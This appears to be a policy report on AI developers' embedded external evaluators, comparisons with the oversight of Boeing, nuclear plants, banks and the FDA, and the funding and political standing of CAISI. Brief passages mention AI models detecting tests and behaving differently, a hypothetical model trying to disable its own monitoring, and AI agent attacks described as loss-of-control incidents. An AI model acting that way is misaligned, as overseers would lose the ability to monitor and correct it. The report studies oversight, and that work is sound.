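Only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to have permission to talk to its employees, and none can read its internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak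 to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects these relationships to deepen.

The restriction matters because written records tend to show what a company chose to record. An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitoring system had been failing for a month, and Apollo would then know which logs to ask for. The engineer is less likely to mention it if they have to go through the company's approval process to speak.

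Apollo's publication terms also prevent it from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If the engineer is right about the monitoring system but the logs no longer exist and OpenAI will not confirm the failure, Apollo cannot report it. Apollo can only tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken, but it gives OpenAI the most control over facts that have no written record.

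OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees added to these doubts. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared that OpenAI was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators, and Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Their criticism does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them, and Boise State Public Radio reports no reason from either side. Even if the dismissals had nothing to do with evaluators, other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to one.

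### Control over publication

The companies promised evaluators more independence in public than they favored in private. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The measures they discussed included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once.

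Both companies partly disputed the account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It did reserve the right to approve reports from new evaluators, which matches SecureBio's terms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not seeking to approve whole reports.

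By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, and a week later it announced that it would not have a veto over METR. Well-known evaluators apparently have some bargaining power once a company has made a public promise, but newer ones have less, as the lowest tier shows.

Redactions can still make a report much less useful. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week study of Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews with staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speedup due to help from AI. By one measure, the company had made as much progress in a year as in the previous two. METR's researchers disagreed with each other on some points, and the redactions prevented them from giving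 more detailed estimates.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He also said that METR began this study before the embedded programme and separately from it.

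His argument justifies keeping the details from competitors and perhaps from the public, but it is a poor reason to keep them from a government that can protect secrets. The European Commission could probably demand the unredacted report if that were necessary to assess compliance with the AI Act, while UK AISI and CAISI could only ask for it.

A company can influence an evaluator's report without redacting anything. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but they also said that, when drafting and editing, they had taken into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. Nothing in their account suggests that they hid a finding, but readers cannot tell how much more bluntly they would have written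 the report if OpenAI had been legally required to let them in.

### The White House Accord and audit laws

Political pressure helped bring about these agreements. President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of four safety measures in the one-page text, and OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. Around the same time, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

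The accord has no legal force, though Trump has called it "morally binding". It does not say how evaluators should work, so a company could satisfy it with a team like METR's at Anthropic or with a short review of a single safeguard. The company could also choose an evaluator it expects to be sympathetic.

A law could set a minimum standard, but it would have to be specific. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not define the term. They propose a common system for describing levels of access. A law could then specify the level required for a particular kind of test, and readers could compare reports from different evaluators.

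Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 take different approaches to AI auditors. AB 1405 would require them to enrol in a public register and give people a way to report their misconduct. A register would help a government identify auditors and remove bad ones, but it would not give auditors access to companies. The early version of SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage. This would give developers a strong reason to seek an audit, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the attorney general's staff would need enough expertise to tell a careful certifier from a careless one.

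### The advantages over government testing

Embedded evaluators can start quickly. METR's team was working inside Anthropic less than five weeks after Amodei's essay, while US federal hiring alone typically takes months. Private evaluators can also hire without civil-service pay scales or citizenship rules, and METR and Apollo already have experience with frontier models that most governments would need years to build.

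Private evaluators are less exposed to political pressure than government testers. The White House could tell CAISI to stop publishing, but it has no authority to give METR that order or to dismiss METR's director. Private evaluators can also study training runs, which government testers do not seem to see routinely.

However, METR's team has only six people, which limits how much they can check at a company with about 5,300 employees. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He contrasts them with the larger teams of examiners who work inside big banks. Those examiners also work for public authorities, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them.

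Secrecy rules make it harder to place evaluators inside more companies. Anthropic does not let METR's embedded team share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with the company on other projects. If every developer insisted on a separate team of six, the five with CAISI agreements would need 30 people, about as many as CAISI employs.

### METR's independence

METR has the best claim to financial independence of the evaluators. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments, so a developer that disliked a report could not punish it by cancelling a fee. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR relies on donations from individuals and philanthropic organisations and on public bodies, including UK AISI.

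Developers give METR free access to models and free tokens, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. These could be worth a lot, because very long tests are expensive, but METR could in principle buy them with money raised from its donors, at least for models that are sold to the public.

METR's most valuable work depends on the developers' consent, because donors' money cannot buy access to an unreleased model or permission to work inside Anthropic. METR was not paid for its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic still had a chance to review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR routinely discloses terms like these, which helps readers judge its reports but does not enable METR to insist on better terms.

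If METR published a finding unwelcome to a developer, that would be good evidence that it can resist this pressure. The November study is less convincing than it first appears, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a finding that its models were improving twice as fast may have pleased investors even as it alarmed safety researchers. A report that a developer had broken a safety commitment just before a major launch would be a harder test.

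Evaluators are also tied to developers through staff and ownership. Both recruit from the same small group of people, and a nonprofit would find developers' pay about as hard to match as a government does. Developers can also try to buy an evaluator outright. According to a report that Mowshowitz relays, OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but oversight is fragile if it depends on an evaluator's owners rejecting such offers.

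### Whether governments become less dependent

Private evaluators can reduce the public's reliance on what developers say about themselves, but they do much less to reduce a government's reliance on developers, because the companies still control access and most of the evidence.

METR works with UK AISI and gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office, so both bodies can draw on its general testing expertise. But its confidentiality terms at Anthropic bar the embedded team from sharing its work even with colleagues, so the team presumably cannot brief officials at either body on what it has seen. Most of what governments learn will come from the published report, after Anthropic's redactions, and they cannot direct METR to investigate something that worries them.

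Governments may become more dependent if they treat private evaluation as a reason not to build their own capacity to test models. A government that doubts a developer can now have its own staff test the public model. Without those staff, it would rely on METR to check Anthropic's claims and have no good way to verify METR's findings. METR could make an honest mistake, and because Anthropic chose METR, there might be no second evaluator with the same access to catch it.

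The arrangement would help governments more if they controlled the parts that now depend on developers' goodwill. A law could stop developers from ending evaluations early, entitle officials to read the unredacted reports, and let a public body approve evaluators. A levy on developers could pay for the evaluations, with someone other than the developers deciding who gets the money. An evaluator could then anger one company without losing its income or access. The public body would still need a few people who could read a long technical report and notice, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, that some transcripts were missing.

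## How other regulators have relied on the industries they oversee

For decades, governments have relied on companies to help check aircraft, nuclear plants, banks and medicines. The table shows what American regulators needed in each industry and how they tried to limit the companies' influence.

| Industry | What the regulator lacked | What companies provided | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
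| Aircraft | Engineers | Employees who certify parts of their own company's aircraft | Government engineers supervise them and keep the riskiest items |
| Nuclear power | Daily knowledge of each plant | A permanent place on site | Limits on the length of postings and on contact with plant staff |
| Banking | A close view of large, complicated banks | Access for examiners based inside them | Managers review examiners' findings |
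| Medicines | Money for reviewers | Fees | Government staff make the decision |

### Aircraft makers that certify their own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every aircraft design made in the United States, but it has too few engineers to check everything itself. For more than 50 years it has delegated some of this work to people in the industry. Under the present system, which began in 2005, employees paid and supervised by Boeing inspect, test and approve parts of its aircraft on the government's behalf.

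Company employees were supposed to handle the routine parts of a design while FAA engineers kept the new and risky ones. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this division of work broke down. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks, or 87%.

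The FAA also gave Boeing responsibility for safety documents on MCAS that FAA engineers had originally kept for themselves. MCAS was new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a fault in a single sensor. The FAA later commissioned a technical panel, which found that the agency could not independently assess Boeing's work on MCAS. If FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have seen that the software could overpower the pilots' other controls. MCAS contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

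The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff. Its 24 engineers, only six of them senior, supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated authority, or roughly 63 each. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two FAA technical staff, some of them new to the work. A month before the FAA approved the 737 MAX, unions representing its staff warned that the office was focused on meeting Boeing's certification needs and put few resources into oversight.

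Boeing's delegated employees knew more than the FAA did, but the FAA did not always learn what they knew. Several raised concerns inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Boeing's procedures also restricted their direct contact with FAA staff, much as OpenAI restricts whom Apollo's evaluators can talk to. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the delegated employees said they had experienced "undue pressure".

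The committee's staff blamed regulatory capture. The US Transportation Department's inspector general was more restrained, concluding in a 2021 audit that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the auditors agreed that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf were not independent enough. The process was therefore inadequate, and following it more carefully might not have prevented the crashes.

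US aviation had a very good safety record under delegation. US airlines had only one passenger fatality between 2010 and 2018, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The House committee's staff believe this record made the FAA and Boeing complacent. The record also suggests that delegation can work when the technology is familiar and the regulator keeps enough expertise to recognise what is new.

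### Reforms that did not fix the problem

Insurance Journal (2021) reports that Congress passed a law in December 2020 requiring changes at the FAA and more staff for the division that oversees Boeing. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787.

An expert panel set up under the new law interviewed more than 250 people and made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone. According to its report, published by the FAA, some interviewees, including delegated employees, doubted that Boeing's system for reporting safety problems would protect them from retaliation. The FAA accepted every recommendation in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

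In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a two-month-old 737 MAX shortly after take-off. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA was still not overseeing Boeing's factories effectively. The agency had completed more than 300 audits in three years, when its rules required only 54. But inspectors decided for themselves what to examine, often chose processes they already knew, and rarely worked outside the weekday first shift.

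Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, so 300 audits would have covered less than 5% of them even if each had examined a different process. Boeing had data showing which areas and shifts produced the most rework, which would have helped inspectors decide where to look. The inspectors did not ask for this data when they assessed the risks at the 787 assembly plant, and no FAA rule required them to.

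The FAA's managers also lacked information that their own agency held. They began a request to expand Boeing's delegated powers without knowing about ongoing investigations into undue pressure on the employees who used those powers.

Fines did little to change Boeing's behaviour. Boeing paid $12 million in a 2015 settlement covering 13 FAA enforcement cases and investigations, and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits exceeded $80 billion during the years when most of the violations occurred. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a later settlement of $1.21 million in two cases of alleged pressure on employees doing work the FAA had delegated to Boeing. The FAA said a 2020 law would allow larger penalties for such pressure.

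### Inspectors stationed at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also puts people inside the companies it oversees, but they work for the government. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* traces these postings to a trial in 1974. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, the commission assigned 20 resident inspectors to plants in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident the next year sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating plant site had resident inspectors.

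Resident inspectors, who are stationed at nuclear plants, do much of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) inspection work, with help from specialists in its regional and national offices. They can learn how a plant normally runs and notice changes, which is much harder on an occasional visit. The plant gives them access, but their salaries and careers depend on the NRC.

Inspectors usually live near the plant, where their neighbours may work for the company. The NRC (2022) therefore discourages inspectors from social activities that involve plant employees, and requires them to disclose any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. An inspector can stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

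The NRC used to limit inspectors to five years at a plant. An NRC staff paper (1997) said this rule appeared to have helped inspectors stay objective, but the agency planned to try seven years to balance objectivity with experience. If an inspector needs a year to learn a plant, learning takes up a fifth of a five-year posting and a seventh of a seven-year one.

The evidence that these rules work comes mainly from the NRC, which has an interest in defending its programme. The rules have also at times been unclear. The commission's inspector general investigated inconsistent guidance on resident inspectors' postings and objectivity, and NRC employees who held securities they were not allowed to own (NRC OIG, 2025).

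The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own research office, and it runs staff qualification programmes, which NRC OIG examined in *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Qualification Programs* (2025). Resident inspectors can therefore get technical help from colleagues who do not work at the plant every day.

### Examiners inside large banks

American banking regulators also station their own employees inside the largest banks. But after the 2008 financial crisis, a review of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners often failed to challenge the banks they supervised.

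The finance professor David Beim led the review. He reported that some people at the New York Fed believed supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks" and, as a result, were less aggressive in looking for problems and making banks fix them (Common Dreams, 2014). Examiners feared making mistakes or contradicting senior colleagues. Managers insisted on consensus and put findings through several layers of review, which weakened them. One supervisor described his experience as regulatory capture.

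Beim's report relies heavily on what employees told him, so it cannot show how much earlier the New York Fed would have caught problems with a different culture. But it identifies a weakness that better access to banks would not fix. Even when an examiner found a serious problem, the Fed's managers could soften the finding before telling the bank to act.

Examiners may also want to work for a bank later. According to Mondaq's summary of a review by the Government Accountability Office, the office found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another banking regulator, lacked a process for deciding when to check the past work of examiners who were leaving for jobs at banks it regulated.

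Checks like these could suit AI testing bodies. When a tester accepted a job at a developer, a colleague could review the tester's recent reports on that company's models. This would not require a ban on changing jobs, and testers would know that somebody might later examine their judgements. It would work only if testers kept good records of their evidence and how their conclusions changed.

### Higher pay at the securities regulator

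Congress raised pay at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2002 to help it keep staff. The best available measurements show that employees were happier with their pay afterwards, but they don't show that fewer employees left.

GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) found that staff shortages had delayed important SEC work, such as reviewing rule filings and issuing guidance, and had left the agency mostly reacting to events. The SEC had already tried special pay rates and retention bonuses.

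The 2002 law exempted the SEC from the general limits on federal pay and let it raise salaries to match those at other federal financial regulators. It did not require the SEC to match pay at law firms or banks. In its plan for carrying out the law, the SEC expected to relieve its staffing problems relatively quickly, though it said the full benefits would take longer.

The GAO surveyed SEC lawyers, accountants and examiners before and after the change. The GAO's 2001 report, *Securities and Exchange Commission*, drew on responses from 1,380 current and 336 former employees. Current staff were overwhelmingly dissatisfied with their pay. For *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004), the GAO put most of the same questions to a new sample and received 388 usable responses. Staff were now significantly more satisfied with their pay and with their ability to work flexible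 hours or from home.

But they were less satisfied with their immediate supervisors, how promptly managers passed on information, and the guidance on priorities. They were also more dissatisfied with the SEC's new performance appraisal system. Higher pay evidently did not fix poor management, which can also make people leave.

The 2004 survey could not measure the effect on turnover because it covered only people who still worked at the SEC and left out the 2001 questions about future plans and reasons for leaving. To make the two groups comparable, it also excluded 648 people hired in the previous three years, or 28% of the lawyers, accountants and examiners on the staff list. These new recruits might have been especially sensitive to pay.

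Even a fall in turnover would have been hard to attribute to the pay rise. The GAO reports that Congress also gave the SEC larger budgets in 2003 and 2004 after several major accounting scandals. Employees might have stayed because of the pay, because more colleagues were sharing the work, or because investigating fraud had become more interesting.

Higher pay also did not protect the SEC from political decisions. PYMNTS's *SEC Staffing Levels Dip 18% Under Trump* attributes a fall in staffing since 2025 to departures and White House job cuts. The GAO reports that the SEC has since met with senior managers to identify missing skills. A similar pay reform might help CAISI recruit, but it would not stop an administration from closing posts or moving senior staff elsewhere.

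### Company fees for reviewing medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell new medicines. Companies run most of the clinical trials it relies on, and since 1992 they have paid fees that fund much of its review work. The FDA's own staff still assess the evidence and make the decision.

The fees give the FDA money to hire reviewers, but they could also make it reluctant to upset the companies. Von Knebel associates the fees with faster approvals and with more medicines being withdrawn from the market for safety reasons. He cites no study for either claim, and neither trend proves that the fees made reviewers careless.

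A regulator may withdraw more medicines simply because it approves more. If it approves 20 a year and 5% later prove unsafe, it will eventually withdraw one of each year's approvals. If it hires more reviewers and approves 40 a year to the same standard, it will withdraw two. A fair assessment would compare withdrawal rates for similar medicines and count the patients who benefited from getting an effective treatment sooner.

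A drug company cannot take its application and fee to a more lenient American regulator, so it can put less pressure on the FDA than an AI developer can put on an evaluator it chooses and pays. But the drug industry as a whole can influence the FDA if lawmakers consult companies about the size of the fees or what the agency must do in return.

If a levy on developers paid for AI evaluations, basing it on company size would be safer than basing it on the number of models submitted. Under a per-model levy, a testing body would lose income if more thorough testing slowed releases.

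### What carries over to frontier AI

The Boeing case is especially relevant because the FAA also depended on very few companies. Von Knebel argues that capture is a particular danger in AI for the same reason. A regulator that oversees hundreds of companies can refuse to work with one and still learn about the technology from the others. This is much harder for CAISI, which has only five developers.

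The small number of companies also has an advantage. The NRC had to cover every operating nuclear site, while a government could station testers at all five developers with a fairly small team. It could also rotate testers through the companies each year, so that each tester would spend four years away from a developer before returning.

AI changes much faster than the technologies these regulators oversee. The FAA had almost four years between its early delegation decisions on the 737 MAX and its approval of the aircraft, but it failed to understand one important system. The White House's voluntary framework gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the model's first limited release. A seven-year limit on inspectors' postings would make little difference in a field where tours of duty last about two years.

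Fast development also makes it more tempting to treat a new model as a small update. The FAA approved the 737 MAX as a variant of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967, which encouraged Boeing's engineers to think of MCAS as a separate, minor addition. They paid too little attention to how it would interact with the rest of the aircraft and its pilots. An AI developer could make the same mistake by adding a new tool to an existing model and testing only the tool. Together, the two might be able to carry out an attack that neither could alone.

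Aviation and medicine have much more settled standards than AI. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA decides whether a part meets rules the government has already set. The 737 MAX was judged to meet those rules and was still unsafe. AI evaluators often have to design the test and decide what result would be worrying, so a government that delegated this work to a developer would give it more discretion than the FAA gave Boeing.

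Bank supervision is a closer comparison in this respect because examiners often have to judge how serious a weakness is, so the New York Fed's experience is a useful warning. A manager at a testing body could change "a serious gap in the safeguards" to "an area for improvement" without altering the test data. Keeping the tester's original conclusion on file would let an auditor see what changed and ask why.

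Official approval of private AI evaluators could also make the market less competitive. Von Knebel argues that the main credit rating agencies lobbied for a system of official recognition that kept out competitors, and that the resulting oligopoly contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. A register of AI evaluators would need entry rules strict enough to exclude incompetent firms but not so costly to meet that only the largest could join.

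The biggest practical difference between a closed AI model and an aircraft or a medicine is that the model stays on systems the developer controls, even after release. Airlines can inspect an aircraft after delivery, and an independent laboratory can analyse a medicine bought from a pharmacy. A nuclear plant is more like a closed model, because inspectors have to go to the site to see it in operation. Resident inspectors are therefore a better precedent for overseeing closed models than aviation's system of delegation.

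Nuclear inspectors do not need the company's invitation, unlike METR's team at Anthropic. But AI models, unlike reactors, may detect a test and behave differently, so public inspectors at a developer would need records of how its models behave in ordinary use, as well as permission to run tests. The inspectors would also have to know which records to ask for, as the FAA's failure to request Boeing's production data shows.

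Finally, AI lacks aviation's long record of use and accidents. US airlines make more than 10 million flights a year, and investigators can compare a new aircraft's record with those of older ones. There is no similar count for frontier models, and a developer may be the only one that knows how often its model attempts something dangerous. A government that relied too heavily on developers might therefore take longer to discover its mistake than the FAA did.

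## Building independent public expertise

A government that wants its own inspectors at developers, or just a second opinion on what developers tell it, needs a public body that can employ people with the skills to do the work. UK AISI and CAISI test many of the same models under similar voluntary agreements, so comparing them gives some idea of what difference more funding makes.

### What the UK's larger budget bought

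Developers publish UK AISI's findings much more often than CAISI's. Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with Mythos and Fable. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. CAISI has about a sixth of UK AISI's funding and less than a third of its staff, which could explain why the companies listed fewer of its findings, but less easily why they listed none. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, though, because a company would probably leave out flaws that testers reported in a classified setting.

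The British institute also has more influence within its own government. According to Transformer, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. These connections cost very little, so CAISI could have similar ones on its present budget if the administration wanted it to.

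UK AISI's larger budget did not give it any power over developers. Anthropic shared Mythos 5.1 with American government testers but not with the institute, and the extra £120 million the institute is due to receive would not have changed that. CAISI has no more formal power than UK AISI, but it belongs to a government that can restrict the companies' exports.

### CAISI in 2026

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and Chris Fall took over. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, CNA reported, citing The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

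The administration then imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI played only a peripheral part in both decisions. Its staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before the company took it offline, but the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the investor David Sacks and several business leaders. More testers would not have helped much if the decision-makers paid little attention to the tests.

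Also in June, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times describes resentment inside the administration. Some officials thought Trump's new executive order had given another group the work CAISI was already doing. A national-security memo the White House published that month discussed AI threats and named security officials but not CAISI.

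CAISI published reports on three Chinese models between July and September. No comparable report on an American model seems to have appeared in those months. Each report may be accurate, but a centre that publishes only on foreign competitors will look as if it is promoting American industry.

Fall resigned after a few months, for reasons that are unclear, and the head of NIST became acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

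The White House took a more direct role in federal AI work in the autumn. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate that work, led by National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton and three other officials. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force answers directly to Trump and Wiles and that its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead. A report eight days later said that three of CAISI's senior officials would move to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

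By November, two former officials had told the AP that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same change or a further one. An informal arrangement is harder to check than a written order because outsiders cannot tell who can overrule a finding.

### Independence from companies and from politicians

CAISI's troubles in 2026 came mostly from the White House, while the developers it tests were asking for it to be strengthened. A testing body can be independent of companies without being independent of politicians, or the reverse. METR is in nearly the opposite position to CAISI, because it depends on developers for access but does not depend on the White House.

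Public funding and security clearances make testers less dependent on AI companies but give the administration more control over the testers. Handing the work to a private evaluator has the opposite effect.

Political independence also protects a testing body from companies, which can lobby the officials above it. Some critics quoted by the AP fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. A developer that cannot persuade a tester to soften a report may have more success with a politician who wants the company's investment or support.

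There is a reasonable case for closeness. The AP reports that some people expect it to give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. In June the centre's problem was that powerful officials could ignore it. Experts who work for Kratsios could show him a result before he decides. Leung's position in London suggests this can work, and nobody has reported British ministers stopping UK AISI from publishing.

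In Washington the benefits are still hard to see. CAISI's regular appropriation was still $10 million in November, and its unpublished findings may have influenced decisions without outsiders knowing. Officials could keep the advantages of closeness and give up some control. For example, a law could require CAISI to publish each assessment within 60 days of a model's release, except for details that would help an attacker.

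### The bill to put CAISI into law

Congress has considered a weaker protection. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), offered when the committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act in June, would establish the centre by statute within NIST. For at least the five years before the law expired, an administration could not abolish the centre without Congress.

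The text would include the centre's director in every AI policy discussion that the White House convenes between agencies. The director could also send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. These provisions would have given CAISI a place in the discussions about Mythos, but no power to make decisions.

The director could publish any evaluation they thought appropriate, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director. The text sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, so an administration that disliked a report could replace the director who published it.

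The centre could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules and pay each of them up to the vice president's salary, which was officially about $289,000 in 2025. That maximum is roughly three-quarters of what a new PhD earns at an AI company. Filling all 15 posts at the maximum would cost about $4.3 million a year.

Testing would remain voluntary. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* presents the lack of regulatory power as a strength that preserves NIST's traditional role. But the restrictions on information go further than a non-regulatory role requires. The centre would need a developer's consent to publish anything the developer supplied, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the activity it relates to.

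Suppose a developer told the centre that its model had tried to disable its own monitoring. The centre would have to keep this secret unless the company agreed to release it, and California could not use the company's disclosure in an enforcement case. The centre's own test results might fall outside the restriction, although the company could argue that they depend on the model and documents it supplied. The promise of secrecy could well make developers more open with the centre, but it could also leave the government less able to act on a danger it knows about.

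### What $20 million or $100 million would buy

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. An authorisation is only permission to spend, and Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual spending laws. It can also fund CAISI without this bill, as it already does.

The Great American AI Act, a broad draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. That would put CAISI's budget slightly above UK AISI's present one. Obernolte withdrew an amendment for the same amount. Besides the reason he gave, Transformer reports a more practical one, that a House rule kept the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

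If CAISI spends half its money on staff who cost $250,000 each with benefits, $10 million would pay for roughly 20 people, and the $15 million it has this year, including the loan, for roughly 30. This matches the America First Policy Institute's estimate of 20 to 30 staff. On the same assumptions, $20 million would pay for about 40 people and $100 million for about 200.

CAISI probably could not hire 200 good testers in a year, since UK AISI took about three years to build a technical staff of more than 100. Raising the budget in steps would therefore make sense, if Congress committed to later steps early enough for the centre to plan. A flat $20 million until 2032 would buy less testing each year, because inflation would reduce its value while tests became longer and more expensive.

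### Other places to put the expertise

Some lawmakers want to take CAISI out of NIST. The Great American AI Act would have kept it in the Commerce Department and also made it responsible for licensing and overseeing private organisations that audit models. Developers would have had to use a licensed auditor but could have ignored the auditor's recommendations. H.R. 9363 would only allow the Commerce Secretary to study a move within the department.

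Two people familiar with talks in the House science committee told Transformer that members had also discussed moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, War or State. One reason to move it out of the Commerce Department is that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing that delays a product. The Energy Department's national-security expertise and supercomputers could give CAISI better tools for weapons-related tests, but the president would still choose the person in charge.

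The national AI laboratory proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would deal with hiring more directly. But if the full-sized version cost as much as the Software Engineering Institute, it would need six and a half times the money in H.R. 9363.

Existing research centres could start sooner. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu suggests MIT Lincoln Laboratory as an assessor of the NSA's standards. But the laboratory may be too close to the NSA, because its main sponsor is the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre with a different sponsor would be a more convincing check on the NSA.

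The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has called for "surge capacity", meaning preparations that would let the government bring in outside experts quickly in an AI emergency. The government would have to choose these experts and complete their security checks in advance. This could be cheap. Paying 100 experts for ten days of training a year at the top ordinary federal rate, about $750 a day, would cost $750,000 a year, plus the security checks.

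Many of the best candidates work for AI developers. If OpenAI's agents attacked another company, the government could not sensibly ask OpenAI's employees to lead the inquiry, and employees of its competitors would also have a conflict of interest. A useful list of candidates would need plenty of people from universities, nonprofits and the national laboratories.

Congress has two related proposals. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the BRIDGE AI Act, which would create a pilot scheme to bring specialists from laboratories, universities and companies into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect government networks. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board at the same agency to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks involving AI. The board would have no power to regulate, and its findings could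 not expose anyone to legal liability, which might encourage witnesses to be frank.

| Proposal | Yearly cost | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | $20m | Passed committee; no sign of a floor vote |
| Larger CAISI budget | $100m | In a draft never introduced as a single bill |
| Moving CAISI out of NIST | No estimate | H.R. 9363 would allow a study |
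| National AI laboratory | About $130m at full size | Think-tank proposal |
| Research centres as assessors | No estimate | Think-tank proposal |
| Emergency call-up | About $0.75m plus security checks, for 100 people | Think-tank proposal; related pilot introduced in Congress |

### Prospects after the midterm elections

None of the AI bills the House science committee passed in the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte said then that Congress could combine them into one bill for a vote in December. H.R. 9363 does not appear to have had a vote by the start of December. If it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

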